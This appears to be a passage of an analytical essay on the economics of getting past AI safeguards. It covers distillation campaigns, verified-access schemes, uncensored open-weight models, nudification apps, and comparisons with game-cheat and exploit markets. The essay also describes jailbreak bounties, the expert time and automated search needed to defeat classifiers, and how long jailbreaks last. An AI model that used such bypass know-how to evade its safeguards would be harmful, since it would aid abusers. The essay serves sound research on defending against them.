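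Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it used internet addresses and other technical data to trace accounts to the companies, and in some cases to particular employees. It also says other firms saw the same behaviour. The law and policy site Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee in February. Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own traffic, and their claims are specific. But both compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

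At least one detail in the advisory is doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The mistake is a reason for caution about the advisory's account of which model was used to train which, though it doesn't show that the campaigns never happened.

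How much the buyers gained is also uncertain. EconoTimes notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

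Anthropic has since tried to make each exchange less useful for training instead of relying on keeping buyers out. In October it said early results showed that its new measures left distillers with 90–99% less data to harvest. If so, each useful piece of data now costs ten to a hundred times as much, a far larger increase than faster bans could achieve. The measures lower v, the value of a successful use in the break-even condition, and they also work against buyers whose accounts Anthropic has not detected.

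These measures also affect honest customers. Some developers had to update their software, and Anthropic said the measures could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, which could still mean up to a million mistakes for a service that handles a billion requests. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to customers suspected of distillation. An honest customer who is wrongly suspected may never find out that the answers are slightly worse, much like the customer of a dishonest shadow API, whereas one who is wrongly blocked knows it and can complain. Distillers may be better able to detect the change, since according to the advisory they already test answers for signs of such countermeasures.

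### Identity-checked access to cyber and biology features

Someone defending a computer network and someone attacking it may ask an AI model the same question about a software flaw, and a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask about the same virus. A developer that knows nothing about its customers has to refuse both or help both. If it checks who they are, it can give professionals fuller help and refuse more requests from everyone else.

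Microsoft's complaint describes a general version of this system. Azure's OpenAI models come with content filters, and only "trusted customers" approved by Microsoft get full control over those filters. Customers who handle sensitive data can also apply to change how Microsoft monitors them for abuse, if they meet further criteria and attest to a specific use.

An approved account of this kind would be worth more to an abuser than an ordinary one, because it may remove the need for a jailbreak. Anthropic's experience suggests that fraudsters do go after special programmes. The company said they most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and it tightened its checks on all three. But the distillation campaigns targeted Claude's general abilities, so this isn't evidence of a trade in permission to ask about weapons.

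Middlemen charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a Russian customer through Claude's identity check, which gives a rough idea of what a verified account costs. That price is for ordinary access, which requires only a face and an eligible passport. An account for biology research might also require a job at a laboratory, which the people middlemen recruit on building sites wouldn't have.

A professional also has more to lose. Suppose a scientist who lends out an account has a 5% chance of being caught and would then lose a career worth $500,000 in future earnings. The scientist would want at least $25,000, however little time it took. That price would rule out almost any high-volume abuse. It might not deter someone who plans to misuse the account only once and may have no commercial limit on what they will pay.

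A thief doesn't have to pay the scientist. If a laboratory's key leaks like those in the Storm-2139 case, whoever finds it may also get the laboratory's permissions. Checking a customer's identity at registration is therefore of limited use unless the developer also checks who is using the account later. The developer could require a fresh login from a registered device before the model answers the most sensitive questions, and compare those questions with the project the laboratory described.

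Legitimate researchers have to spend time applying for access. A three-hour application costs $150 at the $50 an hour that Zhang and colleagues assume. Waiting for approval can be worse, particularly for a security team that has to understand a flaw before attackers use it. A hospital or large university can have staff who handle applications, but an independent security researcher may have no employer to confirm what they do, even though their work is just as useful.

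Researchers in blocked countries can't qualify, however good their credentials. Zhang and colleagues don't treat these researchers' use of shadow APIs as misconduct in itself. They propose that developers offer academic prices and sponsored access where the law allows, and suggest that co-authors in permitted countries run the experiments on the official API. The developer would then have a named person responsible for the account, but would still have to trust that person to know what their colleagues abroad were asking.

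## Downloadable models as a rival to every bypass

Anyone who sells a bypass of a closed model (one whose developer keeps its parameters private) competes with open-weight models, which are free to download. A researcher in a blocked country can download one instead of using a reseller, and someone whose requests a closed model refuses can download one too. Open-weight models often refuse some requests as well, but people have published thousands of uncensored versions, altered to stop the refusals.

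### The price ceiling

A buyer with no alternative might pay up to the full value of a bypass. A buyer who could use an uncensored model will pay only for the difference. Let G be what the buyer would gain from the closed model with a working bypass, before paying for the bypass, and U what they would gain from an uncensored model after paying to run it. The most they would pay for the bypass is

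G − U.

As an invented example, suppose a fraudster could make $1,000 a month with the best closed model. A free uncensored model works less well and brings in $700, minus $50 for computing, so the fraudster would pay at most $350 a month for a bypass. If a better free model brings in $900, the limit falls to $150. A seller who spends $2,000 a month finding new jailbreaks, as in the earlier example, needs six customers at $350 but 14 at $150.

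Closed models improve as well. If a new one raised the fraudster's income to $2,000 while the free model still brought in $900, the limit on the price of a bypass would rise to $1,150. The limit depends on how much the closed model's extra ability is worth for a particular job. For writing spam templates, a free model may be as good as any other, so a bypass is worth only the $50 of computing it saves. For a job that only the best closed model can do, U is zero and the free model doesn't limit the price.

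The same difference limits what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. If the developer makes misuse $500 a month more expensive, the fraudster loses only $350 a month, because they switch to the free model rather than pay the full increase.

### Counting uncensored models

Zilong Lin, who led the 2023 tests of jailbreak services, later led a search for uncensored models, described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models, hosted over 700,000 language models by June 2024, and installing them all at ten minutes each would have taken 13 years. The team instead searched the site for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models. They collected 17,104 candidates and mapped which other models and training data each one came from. Their software used these links to infer which models were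 uncensored, starting from a set already labeled, including 1,218 uncensored ones. It classified 11,598 as uncensored.

The team asked 84 of these models 55 harmful questions each. The models answered 69% of the questions on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. The software could evidently distinguish the two groups, although many of the "uncensored" models still refused quite often.

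The total of 11,598 overstates the choice available, because about three-quarters were compressed copies that need less memory, leaving only about 3,000 others. Twenty-five models had more than a million downloads each, and the most popular had almost 20 million. But most of the top ten, which account for nearly half of all downloads, are ordinary general-purpose models that their developers released with few safeguards or none. Many people presumably downloaded them for harmless work.

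The researchers also looked for businesses built on these models. In directories of AI tools, they found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the models behind 65 of these, of which 52 used at least one uncensored model. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and its more expensive subscriptions included stronger models, some of them closed. This is consistent with the price ceiling, since customers were paying extra for what the free models lacked.

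The team collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums, and only 32 concerned uncensored models. That 0.2% share means little because the team used model names as search keywords, and some of those names probably matched unrelated posts. Still, 32 is few for three large forums. Twenty of the listings promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to paid chatbots such as WormGPT, which competes directly with the sellers.

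The low count is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' finding that most criminals who use AI use mainstream products. Either the uncensored models were not good enough to be worth the trouble, or the people using them had no reason to post about them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a leading open one, then counting the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did so in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Chinese developer.

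| Ability | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Overall, best open model in June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber, same model | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Cyber, two leading open models, mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 | AISI |
| Cyber, best open model in October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten two leading American models at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That result came from a single public benchmark, and the same model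 was 6–7 months behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software flaws, found that open models could find and validate flaws within 10–14 months of the first systems to do so. It treats these figures as upper limits.

An open model that trails the best closed models by a few months can still fail at tasks they can do. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It did better than any earlier open model they had tested this way. But when given 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never built an attack that could run code of the attacker's choosing. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows roughly what a perfect bypass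 would have given a buyer. At that time, no open model would have been much of a substitute for a bypassed closed model on this task.

That advantage may not have lasted long. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The two tests used different browsers and methods, so they don't show exactly when open models caught up. But a seller whose price depended on this ability in July could have faced a free competitor by autumn.

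The evidence on biology is thinner. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports how 52 models responded to 542 expert-written questions. The most cautious closed model refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open model refused fewer than half. SecureBio says closed models are only about four months ahead and concludes that their safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are free. But the four months seem to refer to general ability, and a model's refusal rate is weak evidence of how useful its answers are. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI in which an open model was a few months behind on both cyber and biology. Even if the gap in biology is only four months, a closed model's safeguards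 still protect its newest abilities for that long.

### What it costs to run an open model

Open models are cheap to use when a company hosts them. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, which did not get as far. A hosting company can charge so little partly because many customers share its computers. But it can also examine their requests and close their accounts, as the developer of a closed model can.

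Someone who wants to avoid that oversight has to provide the hardware, and the best open models need a lot of it. Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, which is more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre processors. If suitable machines cost, say, $40 an hour, a month's rental would cost $28,800, enough to pay for more than 600 of the simulated attacks at the hosted price of $46 each. Renting might be worthwhile for a group that keeps the machines busy, but not for someone with an occasional question.

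Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best closed models within a year of the closed models' release. Someone with only a home computer therefore has a less capable model than someone who can rent a data centre, and has more reason to pay for a bypass. Other people can't set up a model at all, so some jailbreak sellers can charge them for access to an open one.

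### Nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn a photograph of a real person, usually a woman or girl, into a fake nude without their consent. An app maker can build on a downloadable image model instead of bypassing a closed model's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues describe communities that adapt image models on consumer hardware. The app's customers don't need to know how to do any of this.

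The market was already large three years ago. Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, cites an estimate by the analysis company Graphika that 24 million people visited nudify websites in September 2023. *Apple and Google App Stores Host Nudify Apps with 483M Downloads* describes a more recent search that found 18 apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's that could make nudified images, with total revenue of $122 million. Mukherjee (2026), in *The blind spot of nudity apps*, separately counts 705 million downloads and about $117 million in revenue. The two counts probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

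The apps earn 17 to 25 cents per download, so most people who download them almost certainly pay nothing. Some are presented as playful picture editors, and an unknown share of their income comes from harmless use. Even if only a tenth of the $122 million came from nudification, that would be about 430 times the payments researchers traced to WormGPT, though those payments covered only eight weeks. The difference may be partly because customers can see at once whether a fake picture looks real, while buyers of jailbreak services struggle to judge what they get.

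App stores could do a lot to shrink this market, because they control how customers find an app and how they pay for it. Apple and Google prohibit such apps but removed them only sporadically, and the stores' search suggestions and ads sometimes led users to them. The stores normally take a commission on sales, so they have little financial reason to search harder. Websites would remain if every app disappeared, but card networks could pressure them as they did counterfeit pharmacies.

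On 2 December 2026, an EU ban began to apply that forbids companies to offer AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, since regulators need time to identify the operators and act.

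The fines should matter most to companies with a reputation and assets to lose, such as the larger app store developers or the owner of a hosted image generator. An anonymous operator outside the EU can ignore the fines because nobody can collect them. The ban is also hard to apply to downloadable models. Providers must include adequate safeguards, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example. A company can detect abuse on its own servers, but it can't do so when people run the model on their own computers.

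### Safeguards for a model anyone can alter

Developers train most open-weight models to refuse some requests, but AISI describes such training as "often easily reversible" by anyone who has the model. Only one person needs to reverse it, because others can download the result. If the work costs $10,000 and 100,000 people download the modified model, that is ten cents each. A lasting safeguard therefore has to withstand the most skilled volunteer rather than the average user.

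Tamper-resistant training tries to do this by making a model hard to retrain for harmful work. A model that resists a quick attempt may still give way to a longer one, so it is useful to measure durability by how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo the training. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge could persist in filtered models trained on DNA and proteins, and that researchers recovered it with common techniques. Chatbots learn from different material, so filtering could work better or worse for them. Recovery is also becoming easier because AI agents can now do some of the technical work, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

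In a staged release, a developer gives some users access to a model before publishing it, which can't be undone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the most capable cyber models. Two weeks is enough to fix some flaws the model finds, but it adds little to the existing gap of 6–7 months.

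Some developers decide whether to release a model by comparing it with those already available. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that release was unlikely to add catastrophic biological or chemical risk, because the model scored no higher than similar open ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with twelve others. The price-ceiling argument applies here too, since another free model adds nothing for an abuser who already has a better one. But the comparison can miss a change in cost, because a model that is no more capable than its rivals but runs on a laptop would put the same abilities within reach of more people.

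*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that when a developer withholds a model, the gap between release dates doesn't show how quickly a particular group could switch to an alternative. A well-funded attacker may already have several alternatives, while a hospital's security staff have none. The paper recommends that anyone who claims a restriction buys time should name the groups affected and list each one's alternatives.

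Hosting sites can remove or label uncensored models. Hugging Face relied on user reports, and Lin and colleagues found that it had put a label for content unsuitable for some audiences on only 16.5% of the models they identified. Removing the others would not eliminate them, because 33% were also on at least one of five other sites, but it could make them harder for beginners to find. Stricter moderation would also affect models that security professionals and novelists use lawfully. Enforcing licences is another option, since 25 of the 52 websites in the study used an uncensored model commercially in breach of its licence.

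### The case for open release

Many people who benefit from open models have no interest in evading anything. AISI notes that users can run a model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear, and that some safety research requires access to a model's parameters. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers. A researcher in a blocked country can name the exact model used in an experiment, which a shadow API's customers can't do confidently. The economic benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to rapid adoption, including more contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, but acknowledges that direct evidence is limited.

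Defenders of computer networks use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports Papadatos on this point, because even when a defender has already written a fix, an attacker needs only $1,000 and the time before users install it.

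## Measuring a safeguard by what it costs to get past it

A bypass that costs ten times as much as another may get past a stronger safeguard, but its price also depends on what sellers pay for labour, how many of them compete and how much buyers want the product. For example, CAPTCHA solvers' pay fell steeply after 2007 as employers moved the work to countries with lower wages, so the fall isn't evidence that the puzzles had become weaker. To find out whether prices track strength, researchers need a measure of strength that doesn't come from the market.

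### A test with game cheats

In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) obtained both measures for online shooting games. Most cheats for these games show a player where opponents are hiding or aim the weapon automatically. Game companies respond with anti-cheat software, which runs on the player's computer and looks for tampering. Players it catches may be banned.

The team studied 80 websites that sold cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites charged $10 to $240 a month for subscriptions and typically accepted payment cards. To estimate revenue, the team multiplied each site's traffic by its average monthly price and by 0.7–4%, the share of visitors who buy something at an ordinary online shop. This gave a total of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. The true figure could be higher, because payment records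 from a lawsuit showed that one site had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the team's method gave at most 3,699.

To measure strength, the team ran 14 tests on the anti-cheat systems of 11 games in late 2023. Most tests imitated something a cheat might do, such as altering the game's files, and the team recorded whether the system blocked it, crashed the game, banned the player or did nothing. They then ranked the games and compared the ranking with average prices at 21 of the sites.

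The correlation between price and strength was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Price had almost no correlation with the number of people playing the game (−0.101). The team also checked the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to see how often sellers listed their cheats as working. Stronger systems kept cheats offline longer, with a correlation of −0.765 between strength and working time.

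| Game | Anti-cheat rank (1 = strongest) | Average time cheats worked | Cheats tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1 | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 2 | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 3 | 87.7% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 4 | 83.3% | 16 |
| The Finals | 5 | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 6 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 7 | 77.2% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8 | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 9 (tied) | 86.2% | 11 |
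| Team Fortress 2 | 9 (tied) | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | 11 | 98% | 3 |

Interruptions raise a cheat's effective price. A cheat that costs $100 a month and works half the time costs $200 per month of use. But every game had cheats for sale, and every game except Rainbow Six Siege had at least one that worked throughout the 37 days, so a buyer who chose well could have avoided interruptions in those games.

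Eleven games is a small sample. By a standard calculation, the true correlation between price and strength is somewhere from 0.81 to 0.99, and the correlation between price and popularity is from −0.66 to 0.53. So strength almost certainly matters, but popularity could still have a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect. Both ranges should probably be wider, because several of the games share an anti-cheat supplier.

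The correlation also describes averages, and differences between sites obscured it when the team entered every cheat's price separately. The busiest site charged an average of $13.80 a month and another charged $128, so a single advertised price is a poor guide to a game's defences. Two of the study's minor results, the correlations of price with a game's age and with the number of cheats on sale, can't be right if they cover the same 11 games as the others. Both would fit if their signs were reversed, so they are probably misprints that don't affect the main finding.

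The tests left out checks that companies run on their own servers, such as software that looks for suspicious play. Counter-Strike 2 reportedly uses such software, so it may be better defended than its rank implies. The team also excluded Escape from Tarkov because it penalises losing so heavily. Cheats may be especially valuable to its players for that reason, so including it could have shown whether prices rise when buyers want a cheat more.

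*Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 conference talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia, describes six months of monitoring and prices of $12 to $220 a month. Its average working times of 50% and 86.2% are identical to the 2024 figures for Valorant and Counter-Strike 2, and its traffic figures for the leading sites are also unchanged. The talk therefore appears to use much of the same data and adds little independent support.

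### Why price followed the defence

Collins and colleagues suggest that a stronger anti-cheat system makes a cheat more expensive to develop, and that sellers pass on the cost. The formula for a seller's cost per customer, F/N + c, helps explain why a game's popularity might not affect the price. Suppose a seller spends $20,000 a month on programming to keep a cheat working and has 500 customers. Each customer must pay at least $40 to cover that cost. If a better anti-cheat system doubles the work, the minimum rises to $80. If the game's audience doubles instead, the seller could spread the cost over more customers, but a bigger audience also attracts rival sellers. Each seller may then end up with about as many customers as before and charge the same price.

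Prices can track costs in this way only if buyers can tell whether a product works. A player knows within minutes whether a cheat shows opponents through walls, and many sites publish reviews. Collins and colleagues found no evidence of scams or malware on the popular sites. But buyers of jailbreak services struggle to judge what they get, so the price is very weak evidence of how well AI models refuse.

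Costs unrelated to the technology can also affect supply. The game company Bungie successfully sued several sites that sold cheats for its game Destiny 2. All of them stayed in business, but only one still offered a cheat for that game. A lawsuit can therefore make cheats scarcer even if the anti-cheat software doesn't change.

The subscription price also excludes what a buyer loses if caught. The company Intorqa estimates that 15 games together banned an average of 413,000 players a month, SecurityBrief UK reports. Intorqa argues that bans haven't put cheat sellers out of business because new accounts are cheap and many games are free. Overwatch 2 requires a new phone number for each account, so a banned player may also have to buy an SMS code, though the average US code costs only 26 cents.

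A high price for cheats doesn't prove that an anti-cheat system is worth having, because the price doesn't reflect the burden on honest players. Valorant's system, for example, loads when the computer starts and keeps running even when nobody is playing. It drew strong objections over privacy and security when it was introduced.

### What exploit brokers and bug bounties pay

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its maker didn't intend. Brokers buy exploits from the people who find them, then resell them, often to governments. In September 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for an exploit that could take over an Android phone without any action by its owner, and up to $2 million for the iPhone equivalent. It had previously offered more for iPhone exploits than for Android ones, and its founder said iPhone exploits were flooding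 the market. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits of this kind.

These sums are far larger than the price of a cheat subscription, partly because a cheat's customers share its development cost, while a broker who wants exclusive rights to an exploit has to cover its whole development cost in one payment. Exclusivity also keeps the exploit secret, so it should work for longer.

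The 2019 change suggests that brokers' offers respond to supply, as they should if they measure a safeguard's strength. But the offers are advertised maximums, and few completed sales become public. Offers could also rise because governments have more money to spend, even if phones are no harder to attack. Collins and colleagues made a comparison with an independent score for games, but nobody has done this for brokers' offers.

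A bug bounty is a reward a developer pays for reporting a flaw so that it can be fixed. Apple raised its top award from $1 million in 2019 to $2 million in 2025, before bonuses, which was still less than brokers had advertised. Developers can pay less because reporting a flaw to them is legal and earns the finder public credit. Market prices change with competition and demand, but developers set bounties in advance, so a bounty may stay the same for years while flaws become easier or harder to find.

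A bug bounty usually pays once, whereas a cheat earns money every month until it stops working. According to the 2025 talk, a cheat can earn more than a bounty, and top cheat sites make an estimated $5 million a year. That figure is probably revenue before costs, and the developer of a typical cheat must earn much less.

An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a bypass is expensive. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $25,000 would earn $1,250 on average, enough to pay for 25 hours of work at $50 an hour. If everyone gives up after 25 hours, the developer has learned that the flaw probably takes longer than that to find, but not that finding it costs $25,000.

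### Expert time against AI safeguards

Britain's AISI measures the strength of AI safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Testers tried to find a universal biology jailbreak for each, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests on that subject. They needed 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

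At an illustrative $100 an hour, the expert's time would have cost $17 for the first model and at least $700 for the second. The extra cost would stop many schemes that need a new jailbreak every day, but it might not stop someone who needs only one and can find an expert willing to help. AISI expects a beginner to take far longer.

The 40-fold increase in time is also partly due to a difference in the kind of work. The tester found and applied an already public weakness for the first model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. If somebody published that jailbreak and the developer didn't fix the gap, the next person might need only minutes.

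AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the time required varies widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. According to a summary of the talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

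More capable models are not much safer by default. In a public competition, differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes improvements in safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. That effort has gone mostly into biology, where fewer harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, so strict safeguards get in the way of fewer people.

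### The 2026 tests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. They include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of these safeguards by AISI, two security companies (Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs) and participants in a public bounty. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it didn't expect them to be perfect.

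| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks |
| AISI | About two more days | Some multi-step tasks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak | A working attack on one Firefox flaw |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Public bounty | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |

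AISI tested Fable 5's own safeguards, while the public bounty and most of the testing by outside companies used an older model with very similar safeguards. AISI warned that its times were interim results, and that they don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models, because the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks. The difference between the earlier seven hours and the two days therefore doesn't show that safeguards became several times stronger.

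The public bounty received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, and none produced a universal jailbreak. At $50 an hour, the 1,000 hours would be worth $50,000. But participants faced limits that a criminal might not. They had no access to the model's API, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the model blocked them.

A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic then began paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested. When the chance of winning is very small, a bounty may attract too little work to test a safeguard properly.

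Payouts from an earlier test show the difference between what a developer pays and what a jailbreak costs. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a previous version of its classifiers, and participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000. That is about $15 per hour across all participants, including the hundreds who won nothing. The winners may have earned much more or much less per hour.

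In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology questions. It has since opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 to researchers chosen by invitation or application, according to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*. Screening applicants reduces the chance that a participant will misuse a jailbreak, but it also excludes some people who might have found one.

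OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its next model, GPT-5.6. At $1 an hour, that would cost over $700,000. An attacker could spend much less, because one jailbreak may be enough, while OpenAI wanted to find and fix as many as possible.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts with Astra, compared with between two and three with Sol. Real attempts don't fit this assumption, since an attacker can learn from each failure and some requests may never succeed. Even so, 12 attempts cost almost nothing unless OpenAI notices them and closes the account.

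### Copying, patching and automated search

Expert time measures the effort of finding a jailbreak, but most users never make that effort because many people can use one person's discovery. Some game companies have made cheats harder to share in this way. According to the 2025 talk, they give each player a slightly different copy of the game and keep changing it, so a cheat written for one copy may fail on another. The cheat's developer must then adapt it for each customer or find a more general method, which takes more work.

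AI developers can reduce sharing by closing known gaps. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, tried its collection of earlier jailbreaks on three Claude models, and the number that still worked fell from 130 to 91 to 11. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the last test was finished, so 11 may be too low. The count also leaves out unreported jailbreaks, which are the ones a careful criminal would use.

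How long a jailbreak keeps working can matter as much as how long it takes to find. Those traded on forums usually last a few days or a week. Suppose one safeguard takes seven hours to defeat and its developer needs 30 days to close the gap. A seller has to spend an average of 14 minutes a day finding new jailbreaks to stay in business. If another safeguard takes one hour to defeat but its developer closes the gap within a day, the seller has to spend an hour every day. The second safeguard takes over four times as much of the seller's time, although it would look seven times weaker in a test of how long experts need to defeat it. The seven-hour safeguard is still stronger against someone who needs a single answer, because they only have to succeed once.

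Expert time is a less informative measure when attacks are automated, because a program can search while the expert does something else. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying to use it against safeguards like Fable 5's, and got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of a set of cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. These results suggest that better defences can make automated search less productive too, at least for a while. A useful measure would add the cost of computing to the cost of the expert's time.

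None of these figures measures how much a bypass is worth to its user. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, an attacker would have had no reason to pay for this bypass, however long it took to find. Anthropic had an interest in reporting these results, though it names the models it compared.

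Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at the time if no other tool could have found the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

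Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

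## What decides whether defenders or sellers win

Whether Anthropic's new classifier succeeds depends on the goal. A defender can try to stop abuse altogether, make it unprofitable, or keep harm tolerable without overly burdening legitimate users.

### What counts as winning

The first goal comes from traditional computer security, which assumes an attacker who keeps trying until something works. The defender must then block every possible attack, and a safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 has failed. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley argues that not everyone can face such an attacker. The internet had about two billion users when he wrote, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand potential victims each. Most users therefore could not have had a determined attacker focused only on them.

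The second goal is to make a bypass cost abusers more than it earns them. The third allows some abuse to continue, even when it is profitable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts a version of the third goal for AI, in which developers show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

Whether defenders have won depends on how winning is defined. CAPTCHAs made the least profitable schemes unprofitable but never stopped abuse, and it is less clear whether they were worth the time they took from legitimate users. Gmail users hardly ever saw the messages from Storm's pharmacy campaign, but as far as anyone can tell, Gmail's spam filter did not make the campaign unprofitable. Complaints against counterfeit software sellers badly damaged the sellers' business but may have left the total amount of spam unchanged.

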